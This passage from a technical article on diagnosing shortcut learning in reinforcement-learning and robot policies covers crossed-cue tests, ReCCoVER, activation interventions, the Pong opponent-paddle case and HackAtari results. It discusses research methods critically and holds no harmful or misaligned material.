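| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA without robot pretraining | 34% | 4% | 17% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

A shortcut rate near 100% is much stronger evidence of dependence than a low success rate. The policies almost always reached for the object that the camera angle indicated, whereas they would have failed in various ways if the unfamiliar combination had only confused them.

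SmolVLA failed in most crossed episodes without ever reaching for the wrong bowl, so a failure on a crossed pair is not always a shortcut. But its success fell from 62% to 10% when only the pairing changed, so its return depends on the camera angle in some other way. An examiner who reported only the shortcut rate, which was zero, would miss this dependence. In another simulator, where the background colour indicated the task, SmolVLA's success fell from 98% to 5%, again with no shortcuts.

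Results also varied widely between training runs for some policies. The 17% rate for SmolVLA without robot pretraining has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. In their comparison of models, Gerigk and colleagues say this version showed no shortcut behaviour, which does not fit the average in their later table.

The team then tested a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. In one experiment, the colour of the cup matched the instruction throughout training. In the other, a blue towel in the background also accompanied one of the tasks. They trained one copy of each policy per experiment and ran 40 crossed trials:

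| Training cue | Policy | Success on trained pairs | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The policy in the last row was perfect on the trained pairs and failed every crossed trial by following the cue. The 17.5% in the second row is less certain. That policy took the shortcut in 7 of 40 trials and reached for the wrong side in at most 2 of the 40 trials on trained pairs, a difference that chance could explain.

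*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a similar test on a real robot. In training, instructions to use a red target always came with a left camera view, and instructions to use a blue one with a right view. The test swaps the views and measures how often the robot goes to the target that was paired with the new view in training.

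These studies show that crossed tests are practical on physical robots. However, the policies learned from demonstrations and the researchers planted the cues, so the results don't indicate how common shortcuts are in reinforcement-learning controllers. Gerigk and colleagues also used only two tasks at a time, which makes it unusually easy for a policy to use a cue in place of the instruction.

### ReCCoVER

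With many features, an examiner cannot cross everything by hand. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, automate part of the search for policies that observe a few named features. Their method has six steps:

1. Find the *critical states*, where the policy's estimated return is higher than in any state it could reach with one action. These are usually moments just before a reward, as when a taxi is about to drop off a passenger.
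2. Train comparison policies that see only some of the features. One network learns all of them together by receiving a random subset in each training episode, with the other features masked.
3. Create *alternative environments* by starting from a critical state and setting one feature to a different value. Keep only those that produce a rare state.
4. Run the original policy and all the comparison policies from each altered state for a few steps.
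5. Flag the critical state if the original policy's return is far below that of some comparison policy.
6. Examine the flagged cases by hand to work out where the shortcut does harm and which features the policy should use there.

The third step measures rarity by counting how often the altered state occurred in logged rollouts. If it occurred n times, its novelty is 1/√n, or 1 if it never occurred. Gajcin and Dusparic required a novelty above 0.9, so only states that occurred once or not at all qualified.

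The comparison policies help show whether the original policy failed because it relied on a shortcut or because the changed task is impossible. If changing the taxi's destination makes it unreachable, every policy will fail. If a policy that cannot see the suspected cue succeeds, the task is still possible, so impossibility does not explain the original policy's failure.

In the taxi test, the policy had to collect a passenger in a 5 × 5 grid and take them to a destination. The researchers added a passenger description that normally matched the destination. They then randomized the destination reading while training a policy, so that it had to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states and tried about nine alternative environments for each. It flagged four states, one for each possible destination, all with the taxi about to drop off the passenger. In these cases, a comparison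 policy that ignored the description performed much better.

In the second test, a vehicle had to stop at a traffic light behind another car. The researchers trained a policy that followed the car in front and ignored the light. The method found two critical states and flagged the one at the traffic light. When the car in front drove through a red light, the policy followed it.

After the researchers retrained both policies to use the suggested features, the method flagged nothing. For the traffic policy, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method found only one critical state to test after retraining, down from two. The researchers had also retrained that policy with a car that sometimes ran red lights, so the suggested features may not be the only reason nothing was flagged.

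All the flagged taxi cases came from changing the destination. They show that the policy ignored the destination when it mattered, but they don't directly show that it used the passenger's description. An examiner could test that by changing only the description in the policy's observation and checking whether the taxi heads somewhere else. Changing the description in the world may not work, because the description influences the destination. If the simulator reproduces that influence, the two will still change together.

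The choice of critical states is another weakness. Gajcin and Dusparic focus on these states because a mistake matters more in a near-collision than on a slightly long route. But a near-collision rarely has a high expected return, so their method would usually miss it. For a safety test, the examiner should add states from the hazard analysis.

The method is also far from ready for large controllers. The researchers chose the feature subsets by hand, four for the taxi task and three for the traffic task. They ran the policies for only three steps in the taxi test and one in the traffic test, so they would miss failures that take longer to appear. They call the work exploratory, and its two successes are on tiny grid worlds with planted shortcuts.

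### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

**The edit is off-distribution.** A policy may change its action because the edited input is strange, even if it never used the feature. In the robot policy that ran 2,402 matched episodes, replacing some of the internal content with random noise lowered success by 3.5 points, while replacing it with real content from another episode lowered success by only 1.5. More than half of the drop caused by the noise may therefore have come from its strangeness.

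The remedy is to take replacement values from real logs, try several different edits, and predict the direction of the change as well as its size. The control is especially useful for checking whether the controller is only reacting to something unfamiliar. If the delivery vehicle brakes in 70% of runs when a marker stands on an empty road, but in only 6% when an equally unfamiliar plain post stands there, unfamiliarity can explain very little of the marker's effect.

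**A redundant cue can hide the dependence.** If the depot also has a yellow line before every obstacle, the policy may brake for either cue, and removing only the marker would then have no effect. The examiner should therefore remove correlated cues together as well as separately. Testing every combination of three features, each present or absent, takes eight kinds of scene, or 1,600 runs at 200 per kind. Ten features would take 1,024 kinds, so the examiner can use the correlations measured during preparation to help decide which features to test together.

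If a policy has memory and the marker appeared three seconds ago, deleting it from the current image may not change the policy's behavior. An edit can also have effects long after it ends. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained agents with seven types of memory on simple games. Earlier screens influenced the agents' estimates of the return even in versions where the current screen contained everything an agent needed.

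Wang and colleagues then added noise to one image in recorded runs. In agents with a recurrent memory, which carries information from step to step, this could change which action they chose much later. Shuffling the first few images also affected later choices, and only memory could have caused this because the later images were unchanged.

Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents for this reason. Restoring the same saved memory before each test prevents one test from affecting the next. The examiner should also run two versions of the experiment, one that changes the feature only at the time of the test and one that changes it from the start of the episode. The difference between the results shows how much the policy relies on what it remembers.

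**The feature matters only in rare states.** Suppose the marker changes the policy's behaviour in one run in 200. An experiment with 200 matched pairs then has a 37% chance of including no such run, and even if it includes one, the average effect will be tiny. The examiner should therefore start runs in states where the feature could matter, such as those from the hazard analysis, and report the effect for each group of states. If one of many groups shows a much larger effect than the rest, the examiner should repeat the test on fresh runs, because the largest of many noisy results is likely to be an overestimate.

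Removing the marker makes the task harder, and an obstacle just around a bend may be impossible to see in time. The policy's failure would then be little evidence of what it had learned. A comparison controller, as in ReCCoVER, can check whether the task is still possible. If a policy trained without markers brakes in time for the same obstacles, it is. If every available controller fails, the examiner should repeat the test with obstacles that are visible from farther away.

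### When changing the world is unsafe

Removing a warning marker from a real road could cause the collision that the test is supposed to predict. An examiner can instead edit the marker out of recorded observations, as they would if no simulator were available. They can then measure the effect on the policy's actions, but not on its return.

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes GroundFscore, a score for such tests that uses two kinds of edit. *Null* edits, such as adding an extra object away from the robot's path, should leave the action unchanged. *Causal* edits, such as naming a different object in the instruction, should change the action by a known amount. The team found that amount by comparing two expert recordings that started from the same state.

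Let o be the original observation, e(o) the edited one, π(o) the movement that the policy chooses, a* the correct movement, and Δa* the change that a causal edit should produce. Then

R = average of ‖π(e(o)) − π(o)‖ / ‖a*‖ over the null edits,

S = average of ⟨π(e(o)) − π(o), Δa*⟩ / ‖Δa*‖² over the causal edits.

R measures how much the policy moves when it should not, and S measures how much of the required change it makes. With both limited to the range from 0 to 1, the score is

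2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A rough version of the score for the delivery vehicle would use the marker's average effect as R and the obstacle's as S. With R = 0.655 and S = 0.305, the score is 0.32. A perfect policy would score 1, and one that ignored everything would score 0.

The second kind of edit is necessary because a policy that ignores an input can seem robust if it is tested only with distractions. Liu and colleagues trained policies for a real robot with and without a wrist camera. When an extra object appeared near the wrist, the policy with the camera went for it in 68% of trials, compared with 12% for the policy without. But when asked for a particular object, the policy with the camera selected the right one in 88% of trials, compared with 48% for the policy without.

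Across 36 trained policies, the rank correlation between GroundFscore and success in physical tests for shortcuts was 0.72. For ordinary task success, it was 0.31. This is good evidence that edited recordings can be useful, but the physical tests looked for only two of the three kinds of shortcut that the edits covered. The score may be a much poorer guide to shortcuts nobody anticipated.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts how badly the policy would perform under changed conditions. It uses an image generator to edit real camera images, for example by adding a person or changing the table, and a second model to discard edits that do not match the request. The method then measures, in the policy's internal representation, how far each edited image is from ordinary images. It sets a distance threshold so that the share of images beyond it under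 normal conditions matches the known failure rate. The share beyond that threshold under each new condition is the predicted failure rate.

They checked the predictions with more than 500 trials on real robots in twelve changed conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. Some effects would have been hard to guess. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

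With an error of 19 points, the predictions can't show that a dangerous machine is safe. The method also measures how unfamiliar an image is to the policy, not whether the policy uses a particular feature. An unmarked obstacle might look familiar because the policy has seen many obstacles, yet still cause a collision. The predictions are more useful for choosing a few physical tests to run, at low speed or with a soft obstacle, before anyone relies on the controller.

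## A complete diagnosis: Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

The four Pong policies with identical conditional Shapley values were invented, but trained Pong agents can also follow either the ball or the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found agents that followed the paddle. The researchers started from an explanation that identified the paddle as a cue, tested agents without that cue, and then trained new agents that could not use it.

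In Atari Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down and wins a point when the ball gets past the other side. The game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The team used PPO to train agents with convolutional networks on screen images for 20 million frames. The agents averaged 16.4, compared with a published human score of 14.6 and −20.7 for random play.

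Importance maps for the convolutional agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looked reassuring, because a good player watches the ball to return it and the opponent to aim past it. The score gave no reason for suspicion either, and an inventory of features would probably have listed the opponent's paddle as useful too.

### How a concept bottleneck works

The suspicion came from a different kind of agent, which the team built to be readable. A Successive Concept Bottleneck agent, or SCoBot, chooses its action in three stages:

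1. An object extractor turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Functions that people wrote in advance compute relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. An action selector chooses an action from these named quantities alone. It starts as a small neural network trained with PPO, and VIPER then converts it into a decision tree.

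The named quantities are the bottleneck, because the screen can affect the action only through them. In Skiing, for example, one branch of the tree steers right when the signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. The tree itself plays the game, so its branches describe exactly how this agent decides, whereas a surrogate tree for another policy would only approximate that policy.

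The bottleneck did not lower the score in Pong, where SCoBots averaged 17.2. But Delfosse and colleagues gave them almost perfect object positions, read from the game's memory. To imitate a less reliable detector, they trained versions that used a neural network to choose actions, adding noise to the positions and leaving out 5% of detections. These learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. The approach also needs a suitable list of concepts. Delfosse and colleagues note that a list of objects does not describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. A camera-based controller for real equipment could have the same problem with the shape of a road.

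### Why the shortcut paid

In the Pong example, the tree based its action on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led the team to examine the opponent, whose paddle turned out to follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every 10 frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

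An agent that stays level with the opponent's paddle therefore stays roughly level with the ball, and doing anything else would earn it little extra reward in training. But the distance to the ball is an equally simple quantity, so simplicity does not explain why the SCoBots followed the paddle instead. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle is more reliable to follow because the ball flickers on the screen. This could explain why a convolutional agent follows the paddle, but it is less convincing for SCoBots that received object positions from the game's memory.

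Because the correlation appeared under random play, it comes from the opponent's program and not from the behavior of a trained policy. It may be somewhat weaker in skilled play, because an agent scores only when the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights. But the ball is then at the far end of the screen, where the position of the agent's own paddle hardly matters, so training probably contained few moments when the agent lost a point by following the opponent's paddle.

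### Hiding the opponent

In the first test, the team made the opponent invisible but let it play as usual. The agents had been trained only on the ordinary game. The convolutional agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play, and DQN agents had similar drops.

This shows that the agents' return depends on seeing the opponent. It also makes it unlikely that the convolutional agents used the opponent's paddle only for aiming, which would have been an innocent explanation. If they had, they should still have been able to catch the ball, but they could not.

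The test is less informative about the rule the convolutional agents had learned, because a screen with only one paddle is unlike those seen in training, and a convolutional network might handle it badly even if it normally tracked the ball. Hiding something else as a control, such as part of the displayed score, would help check this. The SCoBots' result is easier to interpret because the tree shows that they use the distance between the paddles, and hiding the opponent removes one of the two positions needed to calculate it.

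### Freezing the opponent

A narrower test keeps both paddles on the screen but freezes the opponent's from the moment it hits the ball until the agent returns it. This removes the correlation between the ball and the opponent's paddle just when the agent has to get into position.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for this test, averaged over three training runs. PPO agents trained on the ordinary game scored 16.0 on it and −12.6 against the freezing opponent. Agents trained against the freezing opponent scored 18.1 against it, so the changed game is not too hard for this kind of agent.

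The game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places in memory, and overwriting one of them has no effect because the game restores it at the next step. An examiner who overwrote that one would see no drop in score and might conclude that the policy ignored the opponent. An examiner therefore needs to check that an intervention has changed the feature before interpreting the result.

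A policy that copied the opponent's height would wait where the opponent had struck the ball and catch only balls that arrived near that height. This fits the result quite well. A score of −12.6 means losing by about 21 points to 8, while random play scored −20.1, or about 21 to 1. The paper's description of the agents as incapable of catching the ball is too strong, since they could hardly have won eight points a game without returning it.

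The partial success could also come from a policy that uses both the ball and the opponent's paddle. Recording where the agent moves its paddle would help distinguish this policy from pure copying, because an agent that only copied its opponent would keep its paddle at the opponent's height wherever the ball went.

Unfamiliarity also remains a possible explanation, though a weaker one than when the opponent was invisible. Each image looks ordinary, but a motionless opponent with a ball flying away from it is rare in normal play, and these agents see four consecutive frames, so they can detect the lack of movement. An examiner could avoid this problem by changing only what the agent sees. The real opponent would play normally, but the agent would see its paddle moving as it had in some other rally. That movement would look natural but no longer reveal where the ball was.

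### Training without the opponent

Finally, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. These averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. They won by hitting steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach, without using its position.

The retrained agents' success shows that Pong is playable without seeing the opponent, so the hidden-opponent test had not made the task impossible. It does not show what the original agents relied on, because the retrained agents are different policies. The retrained agents also lacked several other concepts, including colour and speed. This doesn't affect the conclusion that the task is possible, but it means a change in score can't be attributed to removing the opponent alone.

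### From the readable agents to the convolutional ones

The tree is direct evidence only about the SCoBots. The convolutional agents had different inputs and a different network, and could have learned another rule from the same game. But the opponent follows the ball whichever agent is playing, so the same shortcut was available to them, and it remains a hypothesis that they use it too.

The case against the convolutional agents therefore relies on the tests that researchers ran on them directly, which show that the agents' return depends on seeing the opponent and on how it moves. The agents very likely used the opponent's paddle to position their own, but nobody has shown that they calculate the distance between the paddles or that they ignore the ball. The exact strategy may not matter much for a safety decision, since the controller fails either way when the opponent behaves differently.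 It matters more to an engineer who wants to predict which other changes will cause problems.

A readable agent can thus be useful even if nobody intends to deploy it. Training one on the same task may reveal a shortcut that the task allows, which the examiner can then check for in the real controller. But even if the readable agent uses the right feature, the real controller may still use the wrong one.

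### Making the game easier

The Pong result leaves open how many other agents would fail after a similarly small change. A lower score on a changed game could just mean that the game is harder, so HackAtari includes many *simplifications*, such as removing an enemy or stopping traffic. If people do as well or better on the simplified game and the agent does worse, added difficulty probably doesn't explain the agent's drop.

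The 2024 paper tested PPO agents on nine changes, not all of them simplifications, and compared them with at least three people per game:

| Game and change | Agents, original game | Same agents, changed game | Agents trained on changed game | People, original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
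| Freeway, cars move in line | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 → 22.4 |
| Frostbite, ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 → 29,360 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

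The agents' scores fell in every row, but for different reasons. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points. The simplified game has no monkeys, so agents that had learned to punch them lost their source of points. The reward is wrong here, and even agents trained on the simplified game scored nothing. Agents did learn to reach the baby in another version that sometimes started them on a higher floor. In Donkey Kong, agents trained without barrels also scored zero, which the paper explains by saying they had never been rewarded for reaching the end of the level. The zero scores of agents trained on these simplified games are therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

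Boxing with one arm is also harder for people, so that result does not rule out added difficulty as the explanation. The Ms. Pac-Man result is more suggestive, because agents trained on the new maze did nearly as well as agents in the original one. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the original agents had memorized a route instead of learning to navigate. That seems plausible, but the score does not show which cues guided them.

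In Freeway, where the player crosses a road full of traffic, the agents lost more than a fifth of their score when all the cars were made the same colour, although the cars moved as before. The agents may have used colour to predict a car's speed, or the network may just have responded poorly to the new colours. Swapping colours between lanes would be a better test, because every colour would be familiar and only its link with speed would change.

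The agents lost the smallest share of their score in Frostbite, where the player jumps between blocks of ice. Their score fell by only 15% when the ice stopped moving, but this understates their failure, because still ice makes the game easier and agents trained on it scored more than three times as much.

### The comparison with people

The steady human scores for Pong are weak evidence that people coped with the change. People did slightly better against the freezing opponent than in the ordinary game, but they lost heavily in both, so their scores had little room to fall. The agents' scores did fall by nearly 29 points, but the people's −12.2 is almost the same as the −12.6 of the agents that had supposedly collapsed.

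*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the 2025 preprint that greatly expanded HackAtari from its original 50 variations, uses a much larger human comparison. The researchers recruited 160 people and kept the results of 128 (134 according to one passage of the paper). Agents with several algorithms and architectures did much worse on simplified games, whereas people generally did not. For example, the project page describes agents that cannot cross a road when the cars have stopped. The researchers conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

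The participants always played the original game first, so practice may have raised their scores on the simplified one. Starting half of them on the simplified game would have made this effect measurable. People can also learn while they play, whereas the agents' weights were fixed during the test. The comparison is still useful for checking that a game has not become harder for people, but less useful for judging whether people and agents had learned the original game in different ways.

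A drop in performance on an easier task also doesn't prove that the agent relied on a shortcut. Difficulty is an unlikely cause, but the agent may have met unfamiliar inputs, lost its source of reward or lacked a skill that the original game never required. For example, an agent that has only seen moving cars might wait for a gap between stationary ones. That would be a hidden failure mode, but it wouldn't reveal a misleading cue. The Pong diagnosis is stronger because it identifies the cue, measures its correlation with the ball and changes the relationship between them.

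Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting co-wrote all three papers, so the two HackAtari studies extend the Pong diagnosis but don't replicate it independently.

Simplified tests should suit physical equipment because the easier condition is often safer. An examiner could test the depot vehicle among parked vehicles before testing it in moving traffic. An industrial controller may have no useful human score to compare against, but examiners can train a second controller on the simplified task to see whether a good result is possible. If the depot vehicle failed among parked vehicles, that would be a serious warning, whatever the cause. Passing would be only weak evidence that it could handle moving traffic, because a policy that relied on the wrong cue might also pass the easier test.

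## Testing dependence inside the network

In the crossed test, the delivery vehicle braked for only 35% of unmarked obstacles. The network may have failed to detect the others, or it may have detected them without using the information to brake. The test does not show which fault occurred, and an engineer would repair the two differently. An examiner with access to the weights can investigate by reading and changing the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, while keeping the observation the same.

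### Information that the policy does not use

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that predicts a feature from a layer's activations. To build and test one for the delivery vehicle, the examiner records the activations in many scenes, labels each scene by whether it contains an obstacle, fits the probe to some of the scenes and tests it on the rest. The scenes should be crossed, because in ordinary training scenes a probe could score perfectly by detecting the marker instead of the obstacle.

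An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the policy uses it. Take a tiny network in which m is 1 if there is a marker and o is 1 if there is an obstacle. It computes two activations,

h₁ = m + o and h₂ = m − o + 1,

and brakes if ½(h₁ + h₂ − 1) equals 1. From the same activations, a probe can calculate o as ½(h₁ − h₂ + 1):

| Scene | h₁ | h₂ | Probe's estimate of o | Braking score |
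|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and marker | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obstacle alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marker alone | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe classifies every scene correctly, but the network brakes only in response to the marker. Adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ changes the probe's output from "no obstacle" to "obstacle" but does not change the braking score.

Changing only one activation would be misleading here. An examiner might set h₁ to zero after noticing that it rises when an obstacle appears. With both objects present, this changes the activations from (2, 1) to (0, 1), the values for an empty road, and the vehicle no longer brakes. This result doesn't show that the policy uses the obstacle, because the edit also removed the marker from the activations.

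Real networks can present a similar difficulty. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that earlier researchers struggled to intervene on the features that linear probes had found in maze-solving networks.

### Ways to change the activations

In an *ablation*, the examiner removes some of the network's activations, for example by setting them to zero or to their average, and compares the actions and the return with those of an unedited run. In a network that processes images, the examiner often removes a *channel*, a grid of activations that covers the whole image.

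*Activation patching* replaces activations with ones from another scene. For the delivery vehicle, the steps are:

1. Record the activations in a scene with an obstacle and a marker.
2. Run the policy on the same scene without the marker, but insert the recorded activations into the channels under test.
3. Measure how much the probability of braking rises.
4. As controls, repeat this with activations from another unmarked scene, and with randomly chosen channels.

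If braking rises only when those channels receive activations from a marked scene, they carry at least some of the marker's influence on the action.

*Steering* pushes the activations in a chosen direction. The examiner averages the activations over scenes with a feature and over scenes without it, then adds a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations while the policy runs. The behaviour should then change in the way the examiner predicted. *Clamping* is a variant that holds an activation at a fixed value.

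These edits work best on a direction that represents a single feature, but h₁ and h₂ each mix two, and large networks mix many more. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x̂ = c + Σ aᵢuᵢ, with a = ReLU(Wx + b),

where each uᵢ is a learned direction of fixed length, aᵢ is its strength, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

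‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. In the tiny network, a good autoencoder would find the direction (1, 1) for the marker and (1, −1) for the obstacle. Researchers usually call such directions *sparse features*. The examiner records activations over many rollouts, fits the autoencoder, checks when each feature is active, and then ablates or steers the interesting ones.

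### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, edited a CoinRun agent so that it could no longer see particular hazards. They applied integrated gradients to the third of its five convolutional layers to find which activations affected the critic's estimate, then compressed the results into a few directions. They looked at the images that activated each direction most and identified one direction that responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

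To remove a direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

which deletes the part of the activations that lies along v and keeps the rest. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
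| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and hardly affected other kinds of failure, so the edit did not simply damage the network. The enemy edit was less precise. Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but failures caused by right-moving enemies rose from 12 levels to 97, possibly because enemies can change direction during a level.

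The last row shows that the network had a redundant pathway for detecting buzzsaws. If the edit had blinded the agent to them completely, the agent should have failed about as often as the original did with invisible buzzsaws, but its failure rate rose only 39% as much. Further editing removed at most about half of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws before other abilities suffered. An ablation that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that the policy doesn't use a feature, because the network may also detect the feature in another way.

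The team also found that training on few levels made the network harder to interpret. Two researchers judged 4% to 53% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% in agents trained on 100,000. These ratings were subjective, and the team calls its explanation, that diverse training produces interpretable features, highly unproven. If this explanation is right, methods that examine a network's internals will work worst on narrowly trained controllers, which are also the most likely to have learned a shortcut.

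### Redirecting a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the upper right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time.

In a layer about halfway through the network, the team found by eye that 11 of the 128 channels had high values at the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's preferred action at the square where the two routes split. The action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position but also carry something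 else.

A control with 11 randomly chosen channels supports this, though the effect looks much smaller when averaged over every square of the maze. Patching the cheese channels from a random maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, or 0.88% if the cheese was in the same place. Patching the random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than they would expect if the cheese channels tracked only the cheese.

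They could also redirect the agent without moving the cheese. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. To measure the effect, they took the geometric mean of the agent's action probabilities along the shortest path to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they did not find.

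Each steering vector worked only when added or only when subtracted. The team made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the upper right corner attracted the agent to the corner when added and had no effect when subtracted. An examiner who tries only adding or only subtracting could therefore dismiss a feature that matters.

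The 11 channels represent the cheese, which is the intended goal. Mini and colleagues did not identify the channels behind the shortcut of heading for the corner, so they could partly control the agent but not fully explain its mistake.

Later work on a more complicated game found no such dedicated channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, examines an agent trained with PPO on Heist. In this maze game, the agent collects a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem, in that order. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects either, although a probe could identify the current target with 99.3% accuracy.

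The thesis also shows that successful edits are hard to interpret. In a maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first in 94%. But a uniform shift like this produces activations unlike those in normal play, and the thesis warns that it may not work through the agent's usual mechanism. Likewise, most successful edits to single channels needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

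An edit that kept activations within their normal range gave better evidence. The agent's activations were strongly negative in the parts of the maze it still had to visit, and rose towards zero after it collected the object there. Setting them to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze sent the agent to the remaining arm every time. Even so, most of the thesis's results come from one saved version of one small network.

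### Sparse features in robot policies

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to three much larger networks. These were vision-language-action models, so the results are only indirect evidence about controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In simulation, OpenVLA performed three sets of ten object-handling tasks, LingBot-VLA lifted a pot or pressed a bell, and π0.5 performed four tasks. A real robot arm running π0.5 placed a pot and its lid on a stove, and stacked cups.

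Ahmed and colleagues named sparse features using a list of concepts fixed in advance. Some concepts describe a state, such as "bowl grasped", and others a decision, such as "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and the feature was active at least 5% of the time when the concept was true. People often name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active instead, but that name may not fit the feature's weaker activity.

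The name then had to meet the same limits on new episodes. For OpenVLA, the team chose names using nine tasks and 12 of each task's 20 starting states. They tested the names on the other eight starting states and on a tenth task. Dozens of features kept their names on the new starting states, but no features in an untrained copy of OpenVLA did.

Untrained copies are a useful control for probes too. In the part of π0.5 that produces the robot's movements, probes had a median AUROC of at least 0.997 in the trained network and 0.51 in an untrained copy. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) In the part that processes images and instructions, probes on the untrained copy still reached 0.87, because the camera image and joint readings passed through it and the probes could read them.

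**Detecting failures.** The team trained a monitor to recognize failing episodes from the recent activity of the named features. They compared it with a monitor that used all the activations:

| Policy and task | AUROC, named features | AUROC, all activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
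| LingBot-VLA, bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Naming the features therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but the results on the real robot are too uncertain to distinguish from guessing. Another version of the monitor reached 0.84 on the stove task, catching 8 of 11 failures and raising a false alarm on one of 8 successes. The 0.84 is probably optimistic, because it comes from the best of several versions and a different version did best on the cups.

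With OpenVLA, the monitor's median alarm came 17 to 28 steps after a failure began. With the simulated π0.5, it came 10 steps after. A simple rule that raised an alarm when an attempt outlasted 95% of successful ones took 49 to 148 steps with OpenVLA and 158 with π0.5. The monitor is much faster, but it typically detects a failure already in progress.

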